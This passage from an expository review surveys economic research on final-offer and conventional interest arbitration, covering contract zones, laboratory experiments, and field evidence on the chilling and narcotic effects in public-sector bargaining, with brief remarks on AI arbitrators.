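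Farber and Katz treated the award as a gamble that the parties could not alter. Under final offers, the parties choose the two possible awards themselves, but more uncertainty about the arbitrator still widens the contract zone. If both sides in Armstrong's example have a risk tolerance of 100, doubling the standard deviation to $200 widens the gap between the offers from $126 to about $179, and the contract zone grows from just under $40 to just over $70. Farber noted that a less predictable arbitrator gives the parties more room to settle but makes the awards more extreme when they fail to.

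Optimism makes settlement less likely. If the union expects a higher award than management does, the contract zone shrinks by the difference. Bazerman and Farber cite an experiment in which negotiators estimated, on average, a 68% chance that the arbitrator would choose their offer. Half of all final offers lose, so many of these negotiators were too confident.

Stevens expected final-offer arbitration to encourage settlement by making the outcome more uncertain. Farber and Katz doubted this, because the parties can reduce the risk by moderating their offers. Armstrong's example supports their doubt. If a conventional arbitrator ignores the offers and imposes her own figure, the award has a standard deviation of $100. Under final offers, two parties with a risk tolerance of 100 will get either −$63 or $63, a standard deviation of $63. By Farber and Katz's formula, the contract zone is $100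 wide with the conventional arbitrator and $38 wide under final offers.

Risk-neutral parties would make final offers of −$125 and $125, which makes the award more variable than under conventional arbitration, but they would pay nothing to avoid that variability. For distinctly cautious parties, the final-offer rule may therefore weaken the pressure to settle that Stevens wanted to strengthen.

Bazerman and Farber reached a similar conclusion using estimates of how real arbitrators behave. They calculated larger contract zones under conventional arbitration than under final-offer arbitration across a range of assumptions about risk. Yet parties settle more often under final-offer arbitration, so zone size and overconfidence together cannot fully explain settlement rates.

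### When everyone can predict the arbitrator

As the standard deviation shrinks toward zero, the final offers converge on the appropriate award. Suppose both sides know that the arbitrator favours 5%. If management offers 4.5%, the union can win with any demand just below 5.5%. Management would do better to offer 4.6%, which would force the union below 5.4%, and so on until both are at 5%. Armstrong proved that the offers also converge when the parties are risk-averse.

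Powers credits Crawford's 1979 model with showing that final-offer and conventional arbitration lead to the same outcome in this case. The result holds if the conventional arbitrator awards what the facts support. If the parties can predict that she will split the difference, they have a strong reason to exaggerate, and the choice of rule matters a great deal.

The parties' offers converge only if they make the same prediction about the arbitrator. If the union is sure of 5.5% and management is sure of 4.5%, each will offer what it expects and see no reason to move. When the arbitrator is more predictable, smaller disagreements can prevent a settlement. By Farber and Katz's formula, cutting the standard deviation from one point to 0.2 shrinks the contract zone to a twenty-fifth of its width, so a small difference in expectations can eliminate it. Parties who could rehearse with the language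 model that will decide their case might nearly agree on what to expect.

### An arbitrator who learns from the offers

In the equilibrium above, the arbitrator judges the case from the facts and uses the offers only to see which is closer to her judgment. In Gibbons's model, she also learns about the case from the offers. A fair raise depends on workplace conditions that nobody observes perfectly. Everyone knows the public facts, but the union and management also share a private estimate of those conditions, and the arbitrator investigates them herself. She cannot commit in advance to how she will treat the offers.

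Suppose the public facts suggest a fair raise of 5%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The parties' private estimate is 7%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Bayesian updating weights each figure by one over its variance, so the private estimate counts four times as much as the public facts, and the parties expect a fair raise of 6.6%. In equilibrium, management offers 5.2% and the union asks for 8.0%. The arbitrator infers the 6.6% from the midpoint of the two offers.

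If her own investigation suggests 5.6%, with a standard deviation of one point, her estimate after combining everything is 6.4%. Management's offer is closer to that, so she chooses it.

Under this rule, the arbitrator cannot ignore the information in the offers in equilibrium. Even if the arbitrator did ignore it, the parties would still centre their offers on the award they expected, which depends on what they privately know. A sensible arbitrator would notice this and start to learn from the midpoint of the offers.

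The union could try to mislead her by asking for one point more. That would raise the midpoint by 0.5 points but her idea of a fair raise by only about 0.42, so the union would be less likely to win. Exaggeration therefore has a downside under final offers, even though the arbitrator learns from them.

Under conventional arbitration, the offers are *cheap talk*, meaning statements that carry no penalty and affect the outcome only through what the listener believes. The arbitrator does not have to choose between the offers, so a party that makes an extreme one does not risk losing to the other side's. In one equilibrium, the arbitrator ignores both offers and the parties might as well name figures at random. Gibbons considers this equilibrium doubtful because offers do influence real arbitrators.

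Gibbons also found equilibria in which conventional arbitration works perfectly. The arbitrator could learn nothing from a union's offer alone, since the union would ask for a high raise whatever the truth. But the union and management have the same private estimate and opposite interests, so she can check one against the other. She works out what estimate each offer implies and believes it if the two agree. If they disagree, she rules heavily in favour of the side her own investigation supports. A party that exaggerates then faces the same gamble as under final offers, so neither side gains by misleading her.

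In these equilibria, the arbitrator learns everything the parties know and can impose the award she thinks best. Exaggeration therefore results from an arbitrator moving toward a higher demand without asking why the party made it, not merely from her freedom to compromise.

To get this result, however, the arbitrator must rule drastically at the slightest mismatch between the two implied estimates, and the parties must know exactly how she interprets offers. If parties customarily ask for three points too much, for instance, she has to subtract three points and they have to know that she will. The check also requires both sides to have the same information, because honest parties who know different things about the workplace may disagree. Differing information is also a problem for final-offer arbitration. Samuelson (1991), in *Final-Offer Arbitration Under Incomplete Information*, found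 that its outcomes then respond only crudely to the merits of the case.

Fluet and Gabuthy (2014), in *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, object that Gibbons simply selects the most informative of many possible equilibria. They also think it unrealistic to assume that exaggeration is free under conventional arbitration, since a party may have to pay for experts and documents to make an inflated claim plausible. In their model, the parties know the right award and the arbitrator knows only what they tell her. If exaggeration costs both sides the same, their claims are equally far apart under the two rules. If it costs one side four times as much as the other, the gap between their claims is 20% smaller under final-offer arbitration. The arbitrator can work out the right award under either rule, but she cannot choose it under the final-offer rule.

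Gibbons's model may also explain why arbitrators give the offers more weight when the offers are close together. Well-informed parties can better predict what the arbitrator's investigation will find, so their offers are closer and the arbitrator has more reason to trust them. That accounts for a pattern across real disputes, but it fits Bazerman and Farber's experiment less well, because they set the offers without regard to the facts and their arbitrators still responded to the gap. Also, the arbitrator in Gibbons's equilibrium looks only at the midpoint of the offers, not at the gap between them.

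New Jersey changed its default rule from final-offer to conventional arbitration in 1996, which provides evidence on whether parties make more honest offers when extreme offers are riskier. For cases that arbitrators decided under the new rule, Kong and colleagues simulated what the parties would have offered under the old one. The actual offers were more than twice as far apart as the simulated ones. Kong and colleagues also estimate that final offers give the arbitrator information more than twice as precise as conventional offers do. Both results compare real conventional cases with a model fitted to earlier final-offer cases, so they depend on that model remaining accurate after the law changed.

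## The chilling effect: does arbitration discourage settlement?

Stevens expected the final-offer rule to bring the parties' positions closer together and to keep most disputes from reaching the arbitrator, but a rule can do one without the other.

Suppose ten towns negotiate with their police unions under conventional arbitration. Nine settle, and the tenth goes to a hearing with the two sides six points apart. Under final-offer arbitration, six settle, and the other four go to hearings with the two sides one point apart. The final-offer rule has narrowed the distance between the positions but quadrupled the *dispute rate*, the share of negotiations that go to the arbitrator.

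The distance between the parties' offers is hard to compare across arbitration rules, because researchers usually see only the offers in disputes that failed to settle. If the parties in all the easy disputes settle under a rule, the remaining parties may be far apart even though the rule made everyone more reasonable.

### The distance between the positions

*Interest Arbitration* (Buchheit, 1990) gives one arbitrator's impressions, rather than counts, of police and fire disputes in two states where he worked. In Pennsylvania, which used conventional arbitration, parties often took extreme positions, apparently because they expected the arbitrators to look for a middle ground. In New Jersey, where final-offer arbitration was the default, a party that arrived with an unreasonable position would "almost always" change it before the hearing closed, for fear of losing. By then, the two sides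 were usually close.

The states also differed in other ways. New Jersey's arbitrators mediated persistently during the hearing and told parties when a position was unreasonable, and a state agency gave them data on other settlements. In Pennsylvania, the parties expected little mediation. Each side appointed one member of a three-person panel and wanted to leave that member room to bargain in private. Each side therefore had reason to ask for more than it expected to get, even if the neutral arbitrator never split the difference.

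The gap between offers in New Jersey doubled after 1996. This is better evidence because it comes from a rule change within one state.

Bazerman and Farber calculated how far apart the offers should be in equilibrium. In one example, two moderately cautious parties expect an appropriate award of 10%, with a standard deviation of two points. The parties' offers are 2.5 points apart under final-offer arbitration and 13.2 points apart under conventional arbitration.

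The gap between offers under conventional arbitration depends on how quickly the arbitrator shifts weight from the offers to the facts as the offers move apart. Bazerman and Farber assumed that the weight on the facts starts at 74% and rises steadily, reaching 100% when the gap is 17 points. If it starts at 25%, as they assumed to represent Bloom's results, the offers are 45 points apart. If it starts at 74% but rises about three times as fast, they are only 1.8 points apart, which is closer than under final-offer arbitration. A conventional arbitrator who quickly gives extreme offers less weight could therefore restrain the parties just as well as final-offer arbitration does.

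The final-offer rule doesn't make everyone moderate either. In a 2025 laboratory experiment, the arbitrator's idea of a fair outcome depended on the strength of each side's case. Players generally adjusted their final offers in the direction theory predicts, but they made more aggressive offers the more the arbitrator's preferences favoured them.

Final-offer arbitration probably brings the parties' positions closer together than arbitration by someone whose awards follow the parties' offers. How much closer depends on that arbitrator.

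### Settlement in the American states

The usual evidence that final offers also produce more settlements comes from public-sector bargaining in the 1970s. Gershenfeld, in *State and Local Government Experience*, cites a summary of six states. In New Jersey and Pennsylvania, about 30% of negotiations ended in conventional arbitration. In Iowa, Massachusetts, Michigan and Wisconsin, which used some form of final-offer arbitration, between 6% and 16% of negotiations ended in arbitration. (New Jersey counts as a conventional state here because the summary dates from 1977, the year the state adopted its final-offer default.)

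These states chose their own rules, so the rule may not explain the difference. For example, a legislature might be more willing to adopt final-offer arbitration if its towns and unions already got along well, and those towns and unions would settle more often under any rule.

The rules also differed among the final-offer states. In Massachusetts the arbitrator chose a whole package, while in Iowa she decided issue by issue and could also pick the recommendation of an earlier fact-finder. These two states had the lowest arbitration rates of the six, although Iowa should have had many more arbitrations than Massachusetts if the fear of losing everything drives parties to settle.

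Other institutions can greatly affect how many disputes reach arbitration. In Massachusetts, 97 cases went to arbitration in the two years before a joint committee of union and municipal representatives began supervising disputes. The committee could send in mediators, order more talks or choose the form of arbitration. Of the 221 cases it took on between September 1978 and January 1980, only seven went to arbitration.

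The economy also affects how often parties settle. In the early 1980s, about ten attorneys in Pennsylvania and New Jersey told Gershenfeld that far fewer cases were reaching arbitration, perhaps half as many as before. They attributed the decline to longer contracts, the threat of layoffs and small towns' growing habit of copying a neighbour's settlement. They reported a decline in both states, even though the two had different rules by then.

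Counting awards can also exaggerate the number of real disputes. Sometimes the parties settle privately and ask the arbitrator to issue their agreement as an award, so that the arbitrator takes responsibility for it. Buchheit cites a rough guess by Richard Lester, who studied New Jersey's system, that between half and two-thirds of the state's conventional awards in 1987 came from such agreements, compared with between an eighth and a fifth of final-offer awards.

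If those shares applied to the six states, the rate of real disputes would be 10–15% in the conventional states and roughly 5–14% in the final-offer states, and most of the difference would disappear. This adjustment is probably too large, because New Jersey used conventional arbitration in 1987 only when both sides asked for it, and parties who had already settled had an obvious reason to ask.

The field evidence is more consistent on whether arbitration of any kind discourages settlement. Gershenfeld cites a New York study which found that an arbitration law led about 16% more negotiations to reach an impasse. *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect* (Bolton and Katok, 1998) cites other studies with similar results, including one of Canadian public employees. Even in this research, comparable negotiations were hard to identify. Critics argued that the Canadian study had recorded the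 wrong dispute procedure for more than 30% of its negotiations, although its main results held after this was corrected.

Arbitration usually costs less than a strike, so parties have less reason to settle. More disputes could therefore go unsettled even if neither side holds back concessions to influence the arbitrator.

### What contract zones predict

If final-offer arbitration did cause the lower dispute rates in those states, that is evidence against the common explanation that talks fail because both sides expect too much from the arbitrator.

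Optimism on both sides shrinks the contract zone, so it takes more optimism to eliminate a wide zone than a narrow one. In the example above, with an average award of 10%, Bazerman and Farber's zone is 1.8 points wide under conventional arbitration and 0.7 points wide under final offers. (Their text gives 2.5 and 0.9, which match their table's figures for a less predictable arbitrator.) If the union expects an award one point higher than the employer does, the final-offer zone disappears, but the conventional zone is still 0.8 points wide.

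In almost all of Bazerman and Farber's calculations, the zone was wider under conventional arbitration than under final offers, except for parties who were barely cautious. Optimistic parties should therefore settle less often under final offers, but the state figures show higher settlement rates there. Bazerman and Farber concluded that differing expectations are probably not the main cause of failed talks. Their argument assumes that parties are equally optimistic under both rules, and that the rules caused the difference in settlement rates.

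They considered four other explanations. One is private information, where an employer in financial trouble can prove it only by going through a costly dispute. This theory predicts fewer disputes when disputes cost the parties more. The wider zones under conventional arbitration mean higher costs, so it too wrongly predicts fewer disputes there. Another explanation is that both sides commit themselves to positions they can't easily abandon, but it doesn't clearly predict which rule leads to more disputes.

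The other two explanations fit the state figures better. Suppose a union would settle for 6% but plans to ask the arbitrator for 10%. It may refuse to suggest 8% during the talks, in case the employer quotes that figure at the hearing. The further apart the planned offers are, the more each side risks by conceding, so this fear would discourage settlement more under conventional arbitration. If this explanation is right, the distance between the offers does affect the dispute rate. It also suggests a different remedy, which is for arbitrators to keep settlement offers out of evidence, as courts do at trial.

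The last explanation is that the final-offer rule forces a party to think about how its offer will look to someone else, which it can easily ignore under conventional arbitration. Bazerman and Farber cite laboratory studies in which taking the other side's perspective led negotiators to concede more.

The width of the contract zone may also be a poor guide to settlement. Babcock, Loewenstein and Wang (1995), in *The relationship between uncertainty, the contract zone, and efficiency*, had 80 pairs bargain over a wage, with a charge for every minute of delay. On average, pairs with a wide zone settled faster than pairs with a narrow one when the players did not know each other's limits (275 seconds compared with 329), but slower when they did (150 compared with 108). The evidence for this reversal was statistically weak, but the reversal makes sense, because a large surplus that both sides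 can see gives them more to fight over.

### Experiments with random awards

In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns the rules, so the parties cannot choose rules that suit them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1990; final version 1992), Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues had pairs of players bargain over how to divide a sum of money. They replaced the arbitrator with random draws and used the same distribution of "fair" awards under different rules.

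Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, found that 33.8% of negotiations failed under one version of conventional arbitration, compared with 11.2% when failure meant that both players lost everything. Ashenfelter and colleagues found that the dispute rate under final-offer arbitration was at least as high as under comparable conventional arbitration. They also found fewer disputes when conventional awards were harder to predict, which suggests that the players were cautious on average.

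Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, points out a possible flaw. Under conventional arbitration, the players saw 100 past draws, but under final offers they saw pairs of past offers and the arbitrator's choice from each pair. The chosen offers never included the most extreme draws, so the arbitrator may have looked more predictable under final offers, which would give cautious parties less reason to settle.

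In Dickinson's own experiment, 48 pairs of students bargained over $2 a round for 20 rounds. They played five rounds each with no arbitration, conventional arbitration, final-offer arbitration, and the combined rule that Brams and Merrill had designed to make offers converge. Dickinson showed players 100 past draws under every arbitration rule. Disputes were least common without arbitration, more common under conventional arbitration, more common still under final-offer arbitration, and most common under the combined rule. The difference in dispute rates between conventional and final-offer arbitration was uncertain, with p-values from 0.04 to 0.24 depending on the analysis. The combined rule did not bring offers detectably closer together than final-offer arbitration did.

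Dickinson suggests that optimism explains the higher dispute rate under final offers. In other experiments he ran, players who wanted a low figure expected the arbitrator to favour 466 on average, while players who wanted a high one expected 524. He argues that optimists may value final-offer arbitration more than conventional arbitration because they overestimate their chance of winning outright.

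But this works only if the offers are far enough apart. For risk-neutral players in his experiment, the equilibrium offers were 425 and 575. With a standard deviation of 60, a player who expects the arbitrator to favour 524 would put her chance of winning at about 66%. She would then expect 523 under final-offer arbitration and 524 under conventional arbitration, which is almost the same. Dickinson reports that real offers in such experiments are about as far apart as these equilibrium offers.

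Optimism may also matter through Bazerman and Farber's contract zones. If the zone is narrower under final offers, the same optimism prevents more settlements. The theory would then predict the laboratory results but leave the state figures unexplained. This explanation requires cautious players, though, and people may not be very cautious when only $2 is at stake.

### When people decide

These experiments drew the award at random instead of splitting the difference between the players' offers. Kritikos objects that the players knew, or could easily guess, that their offers had no influence on the award. They had no reason to hold back concessions to sway the arbitrator, so the experiments could not detect the kind of chilling effect that worried Stevens.

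He therefore recruited 20 graduate students as arbitrators. Fifty pairs bargained under each of three rules, taking turns to propose how to divide 259 units, worth about 13 euros. Each proposal from the third on cost 10 units, as did going to arbitration. The arbitrators read the whole record of offers before deciding.

Without arbitration, 8% of the negotiations failed and both players got nothing. The dispute rate was 34% under conventional arbitration and 14% under final-offer arbitration. Pairs split the money equally in fewer than half of the negotiations without arbitration, and in 80% of those with final-offer arbitration.

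The awards suggest why. In 12 of the 17 disputes under conventional arbitration, one player had opened with a high claim and the other with a moderate one. The arbitrators gave the high claimant more than half in 11 of these cases, with an average of 151 units, or 58% of the total before costs. The high claimant had requested arbitration in nine of the 12. Under final-offer arbitration, the arbitrators chose the offer closer to an equal split in all seven disputes, and the moderate claimant had usually requested arbitration.

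This is the best laboratory evidence that splitting the difference discourages settlement, but it rests on a comparison of 17 disputes with seven. Each pair also bargained only once for real, without knowing how the arbitrators had decided earlier cases. And dividing a known sum has an obvious fair answer, whereas a fair raise for a police force is much harder to guess. When both sides can guess that the arbitrator will prefer the offer nearest to half, they have little left to argue about.

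A language model that reads the parties' offers would be more like Kritikos's students than like a random draw. If it also favoured the middle, disputes would probably rise in a similar way once the parties noticed, but no published experiment appears to have tested this.

### Private information and the timing of talks

In most of these experiments, both players knew the same amount about the case. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) gave one player private information. Its 204 students took part in 1,530 negotiations. One player had a claim that was strong a third of the time and weak otherwise, and only that player knew which. An arbitrator would award $3.75 on average for a strong claim and $1.75 for a weak one. The other player, who had to pay, made a single settlement offer. If the claimant rejected it,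 each side paid 75 cents for arbitration and a computer drew the arbitrator's preferred award.

The dispute rate was 41% under conventional arbitration. Under final-offer arbitration, it was 56% when the players negotiated before filing their final offers and 37% when they negotiated afterwards. The difference between 41% and 37% could easily be due to chance.

The theory helps explain why talking first worked so badly. Under conventional arbitration, the payer's best offer is $1.00. Claimants with weak claims accept it, because they would expect $1.75 from the arbitrator minus 75 cents in costs, and those with strong claims refuse. Under final offers, a payer whose offer is refused will conclude that the claim is strong and file a generous final offer of $2.50. A claimant with a weak claim could exploit this by refusing too, and would get about $1.80 after costs. The payer therefore has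 to offer at least $1.80 to settle weak claims.

Many payers did not work this out. When talks came first, 35% of their offers were too low for even a weak claimant to accept, compared with 5% under conventional arbitration.

When the players filed their final offers first, the payer committed to a figure before learning whether the claimant would settle. The claimant's offer also gave some indication of the claim's strength, although claimants with weak claims could bluff. In this treatment, strong claims went to arbitration 54% of the time, compared with about 87% in the other two.

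Filing final offers before negotiating is closer to normal practice. The American Arbitration Association's default rules have the parties exchange final offers two weeks before the hearing, which leaves time to settle. Most earlier experiments had the players negotiate first, so they may have made final-offer arbitration look worse than it would be under those rules. But final-offer arbitration does not reliably lead to fewer disputes than conventional arbitration. In a companion experiment where the claimant made the settlement demand, its dispute rate was six points higher than that of conventional arbitration when the players filed first, and ten points higher when they negotiated first.

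Compared with conventional arbitration, final-offer arbitration can also shift the contract zone without changing its width. Deck and Farmer (2007), in *Bargaining Over an Uncertain Value*, found such a shift in disputes where one party gets a fixed payment and the other gets whatever is left of an uncertain total. The shift favours the party who gets the remainder. A negotiator who overlooked it could have an offer rejected that would have succeeded under conventional arbitration.

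### Why the experiments disagree

The next table compares dispute rates under the two rules. The figures for Ashenfelter and Dickinson come from Dorobiala and colleagues' review, and Dickinson's cover two of his papers.

| Experiment | Who decided | Order of events | Dispute rate under final offers, compared with conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashenfelter and colleagues | Random draw | Talks, then final offers | 10 points higher |
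| Dickinson | Random draw | Talks, then final offers | 5–7 points higher |
| Dorobiala and colleagues | Random draw | Talks, then final offers | 15 points higher |
| Dorobiala and colleagues | Random draw | Final offers, then talks | 4 points lower |
| Kritikos | Students who read the offers | Last offers in the talks counted as final | 20 points lower |

Timing explains some of the disagreement, but the kind of arbitrator probably explains more. A random draw behaves like a conventional arbitrator who gives the parties' offers zero weight and decides on the facts alone. Nobody gains by exaggerating to such an arbitrator, so the final-offer rule has no chilling effect to remove. The rule can still cause harm by narrowing the contract zone or by making the negotiation harder to understand. Kritikos's conventional arbitrators often rewarded the tougher player, so in that case the final-offer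 rule removed a reason to hold out.

On this reading, the final-offer rule reduces disputes when it replaces an arbitrator who follows the offers, and otherwise has little effect or increases them. Only Kritikos's experiment supports the first part of that claim. Researchers could test the reading directly by programming a conventional arbitrator to give the offers a known weight, then raising that weight from one group of players to the next. If the reading is right, the dispute rate under conventional arbitration should start below the final-offer rate and rise above it as the weight increases.

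The state figures are inconclusive because nobody measured how much weight the arbitrators in each state gave to the offers. They could reflect a benefit from final offers, or better mediation or easier labour relations in the states that adopted them. There is firmer evidence that arbitration of some kind raises the dispute rate. Conventional arbitration did so in all three experiments that included a treatment without arbitration, although some of that increase arose simply because bargainers lost less by failing to agree.

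## The narcotic effect: do parties come to depend on arbitration?

An employer and a union negotiate every few years, so how they end one dispute may affect the next. In the 1960s W. Willard Wirtz, the American Secretary of Labor, warned that compulsory arbitration gives bargainers an "easy and habit-forming release" from the hard work of reaching a deal themselves. In *The Behavioural, Economic and Institutional Effects of Compulsory Interest Arbitration*, a review for the Economic Council of Canada, Downie (1979) says the most serious reservations about arbitration come from this fear of overuse.

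The narcotic effect is much harder to measure than the chilling effect because it can appear only among parties that have already used arbitration, while the chilling effect can appear in the first negotiation under an arbitration law.

### Habit or bad relations?

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of employers and unions. Half get on well and go to arbitration 10% of the time, while the other half are hostile and go 60% of the time. Using arbitration doesn't change what either kind of pair does next.

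| | Pairs that used arbitration in round one | Pairs that settled in round one |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 50 | 450 |
| Hostile | 300 | 200 |
| Arbitrations in round two | 5 + 180 = 185 | 45 + 120 = 165 |
| Rate in round two | 53% | 25% |

A researcher who cannot tell the friendly pairs from the hostile ones would conclude that using arbitration once doubles the chance of using it again, even though there is no narcotic effect. *Negotiator Behavior Under Arbitration* (Bloom and Cavanagh, 1987) makes this point about real bargaining pairs, which differ widely in how often they use arbitration.

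We can get around this problem by looking at the order of events. Over three rounds, a hostile pair has a 14.4% chance (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6) of settling once and then arbitrating twice, and the same chance of arbitrating twice and then settling. The two orders are also equally likely for friendly pairs (0.9% each), so they should be equally common in any mixture of pairs.

If arbitrating raised a hostile pair's chance of arbitrating in the next round from 60% to 70%, the different orders would no longer be equally likely. The pair would have a 16.8% chance of settling and then arbitrating twice, but a 12.6% chance of arbitrating twice and then settling.

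This comparison removes only the differences between bargaining pairs that stay constant over time. If a combative union president serves for two rounds and then retires, the pair may arbitrate twice in a row for reasons unrelated to habit. A general rise in disputes would also make arbitration more common in later rounds, which would look like a narcotic effect.

### New York's police and firefighters

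In 1978, Thomas Kochan and Jean Baderschneider published the study that started the statistical debate. They followed police and firefighter negotiations in New York State from 1968, the year after a new law gave the parties outside help if their talks reached an impasse. At first this help came from a mediator, followed by a fact-finder who could recommend terms but not impose them. Binding arbitration came only in 1974, so most of the evidence is about reliance on outside help in general.

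The share of negotiations that reached an impasse rose from 41% in the first round to 47%, 59%, 61% and 65% in the next four. Buffalo, the largest city in the sample, reached an impasse every time, while 15% of the police units and 8% of the firefighter units never did. Pairs that had reached an impasse before were more likely to do so again, but the difference was statistically significant only in the second and third rounds. After that, pairs with no such history also began to use the procedure.

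Butler and Ehrenberg (1981), in *Estimating the Narcotic Effect of Public Sector Impasse Procedures*, reanalysed the data with methods meant to separate habit from fixed differences. They too found a positive effect in the early years, but in the later years an impasse seemed to make another one less likely.

Part of their evidence came from the order of events. The next table covers the pairs that reached an impasse in exactly two of the last three rounds, and includes the counts Kochan and Baderschneider obtained when they repeated the test.

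| Order of the three rounds | Butler and Ehrenberg | Kochan and Baderschneider |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement, impasse, impasse | 7 | 10 |
| Impasse, settlement, impasse | 11 | 19 |
| Impasse, impasse, settlement | 23 | 11 |

If there were no narcotic effect, the three orders should be about equally common. In Butler and Ehrenberg's count, most of these pairs had their impasses first and then settled, but this pattern disappeared in the repeat. The two teams included different pairs. Butler and Ehrenberg left out some with long contracts, for example, and Kochan and Baderschneider thought most of these exclusions were unjustified.

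The choice of pairs also changed the overall trend. In the full counts, the share of pairs reaching an impasse fell from 52% to 39% over the three rounds in Butler and Ehrenberg's sample, but rose from 57% to 61% in the other sample. A general decline in impasses would produce some of the reversal even if no pair reacted to its own past.

Butler and Ehrenberg also found a negative effect in their regressions. One version gave each city its own average impasse rate, a method with a known bias when there are only a few rounds. For example, a city with impasses in two of three rounds has an average of 67%, but if you set aside one of those impasses, the rate in the other two rounds is only 50%. An impasse therefore seems to make another less likely even if it has no effect. The other version used changes from round to round and is designed to avoid this bias, so the bias alone does not explain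 the result.

In their reply to Butler and Ehrenberg, Kochan and Baderschneider objected that these methods make no use of data from cities like Buffalo, which matter most to policymakers. That is true, but a record with an impasse in every round fits habit and permanent hostility equally well. Kochan and Baderschneider themselves attributed Buffalo's record to the causes of impasses they had measured, on which the city scored high, rather than to habit. Much of the disagreement was over the term "narcotic effect", which they used for any heavy reliance on the procedure and Butler and Ehrenberg used only for reliance caused by earlier use.

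Parties in New York seem to have become less dependent on arbitration over time. Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues (2009), in *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration*, compared the first three years of binding arbitration with the period from 1995 to 2007 and found that reliance on arbitration had declined considerably. But they had to estimate how many contracts came up for negotiation each year, and they had no systematic records for the years between the two periods.

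### Teachers in British Columbia

School boards and teachers in British Columbia had used conventional arbitration since 1937, which gave researchers a much longer record of binding awards. Currie (1989), in *Who Uses Interest Arbitration?*, analysed 35 years of it, from 1947 to 1981. Her strongest finding was that a board and its teachers were at least ten percent more likely to go to arbitration if they had done so in the previous round. Measures of the parties' attitudes to risk, their differing expectations and changes in uncertainty about awards explained little.

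The effect seems to fade quickly. Neelin's earlier working paper, *An Empirical Study of Dispute Resolution Under an Arbitration System* (1987), found that an arbitration more than a year old only marginally raised the chance of another. It also found that lasting differences between pairs mattered less than expected.

Even if an effect of this size is real, it would increase the use of arbitration only slightly. Suppose a board and its teachers go to arbitration 27% of the time after a settlement and 37% of the time after an arbitration. Their long-run rate is then 30%, three percentage points higher than it would be if past arbitration had no effect.

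A temporary quarrel would also produce an effect that lasts about a year. Bolton and Katok recount that the province's dispute rate jumped from about 3% in 1971 to over 60% in 1972. The boards had accepted a formula for calculating raises, found the results too generous and refused to use it again. If a quarrel like this sent the same pairs to arbitration two years in a row, they could look dependent on it.

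The evidence weakened when Currie returned to the question with Henry Farber in *Is Arbitration Addictive?* (1992). They found only weak signs of a narcotic effect in the British Columbia data and none in a laboratory bargaining experiment. They concluded that any effect in the field must come from something their simple experiment left out.

The most recent large study, Campolieti and Riddell's *Interest arbitration and the narcotic effect* (2019), is more favourable to Wirtz. It used contracts for police, firefighters and hospitals in Ontario from 1981 to 2012. Its statistical model allows for lasting differences between pairs and for some pairs' heavy use of arbitration before the data began. The study found a narcotic effect in all three sectors, although the sectors differed greatly in how often they used arbitration.

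The Ontario study is probably the best field evidence for a narcotic effect, because long histories make it easier to separate a pair's usual behaviour from its reaction to the last round. But grievances that last only a few rounds could still explain the study's results.

### How often parties use each kind of arbitration

At least in the schemes that Downie reviewed, parties who were sure of arbitration sometimes did bargain seriously, although Wirtz had also claimed that they never do.

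| Scheme | Rule | Negotiations that ended in an award |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania police, 1969–74 | Conventional | 28–34% |
| British Columbia teachers, 1960–73 | Conventional | About 30% |
| Ontario hospitals, 1966–72 | Conventional | 11–25% |
| Canadian federal employees, 1967–78 | Conventional | 12% on average |
| New Zealand, 1965–77 | Conventional | 4% on average |
| Eugene, Oregon | Final-offer | 25% (four awards) |
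| Michigan police and firefighters | Final-offer, by issue | 16% |
| Wisconsin police and firefighters, 1973–77 | Final-offer, whole package | 14% |
| Massachusetts police and firefighters, 1975–77 | Final-offer, whole package | 7% |
| Iowa public employees, 1975–77 | Final-offer, by issue | 4% |

Most negotiations ended in a settlement under every scheme, but strikes were not rare where unions could call them. In a sample of 1,400 Ontario agreements from 1970 to 1973, 11% followed a work stoppage.

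The final-offer schemes generally had lower arbitration rates, but New Zealand's conventional system had about the same rate as Iowa's. Eight years later, Bloom and Cavanagh put long-run usage at 15–30% in American states with compulsory arbitration and saw no notable difference between conventional and final-offer arbitration.

None of these rates measures habit, because a rate of 30% could mean that the same towns always go to arbitration or that different towns go each time. In British Columbia, ten large school boards used arbitration an average of 5.7 times in 14 rounds, compared with 2.9 times for ten small ones, and no district habitually avoided settling. Downie found no strong evidence of habitual use anywhere, though repeated use was more common under conventional arbitration. Higher rates of arbitration alone would produce more repeated use. If every pair of parties arbitrates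 30% of the time, 9% will do so twice in a row by chance, but at a rate of 10% only 1% will.

Parties could also come to depend on final-offer arbitration. The economist Gene Swimmer suggested in 1975 that arbitrators who cannot compromise within a round will compromise over time, by letting the two sides take turns winning. The side that lost last time would then have a reason to return to arbitration.

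Dworkin (1977), in *Final Position Arbitration and Intertemporal Compromise*, tested this on baseball salary arbitration. Of the 28 players who went to arbitration in 1974, only six returned in 1975, and five of those had won the first time. In five of the six cases, the side that had lost in 1974 won in 1975, but Dworkin argues that the arbitrators were choosing the more reasonable figure rather than alternating winners, since most of these players had had a worse season.

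Players who had used arbitration before were far more likely to use it in 1975. Six of the 28 did so (21%), compared with eight of the roughly 470 other eligible players (about 2%). But five of those six played for one club, the Oakland Athletics, so a difficult employer is at least as good an explanation as habit.

### Why one arbitration might lead to another

Researchers have proposed several ways that using arbitration could lead parties to use it again. The claims about AI below are inferred from studies of human arbitration.

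**Lower cost after the first use.** Before a first hearing, the parties have to find lawyers, collect figures from comparable towns and learn the procedure. If they can reuse this work, the next hearing costs less and they have less reason to settle. A cheap, instant AI decision would probably weaken this effect, because the second use could not be much cheaper than the first.

It could still lead to many more disputes going to a decision. In Bolton and Katok's experiment, pairs divided 100 chips over a series of rounds. In the later rounds, 40% ended in a dispute when arbitration gave each player about 45 chips on average, compared with 22% when it gave them about 40. But a low price attracts new and returning parties alike, so heavy use, as in American medical billing disputes, doesn't by itself show that parties have formed a habit.

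Each award helps the parties predict the next one, which can narrow the contract zone but can also correct the optimism that keeps them from settling. Currie and Farber's laboratory results are evidence against learning as a cause of the narcotic effect, because their players could learn about the arbitrator and still showed no such effect.

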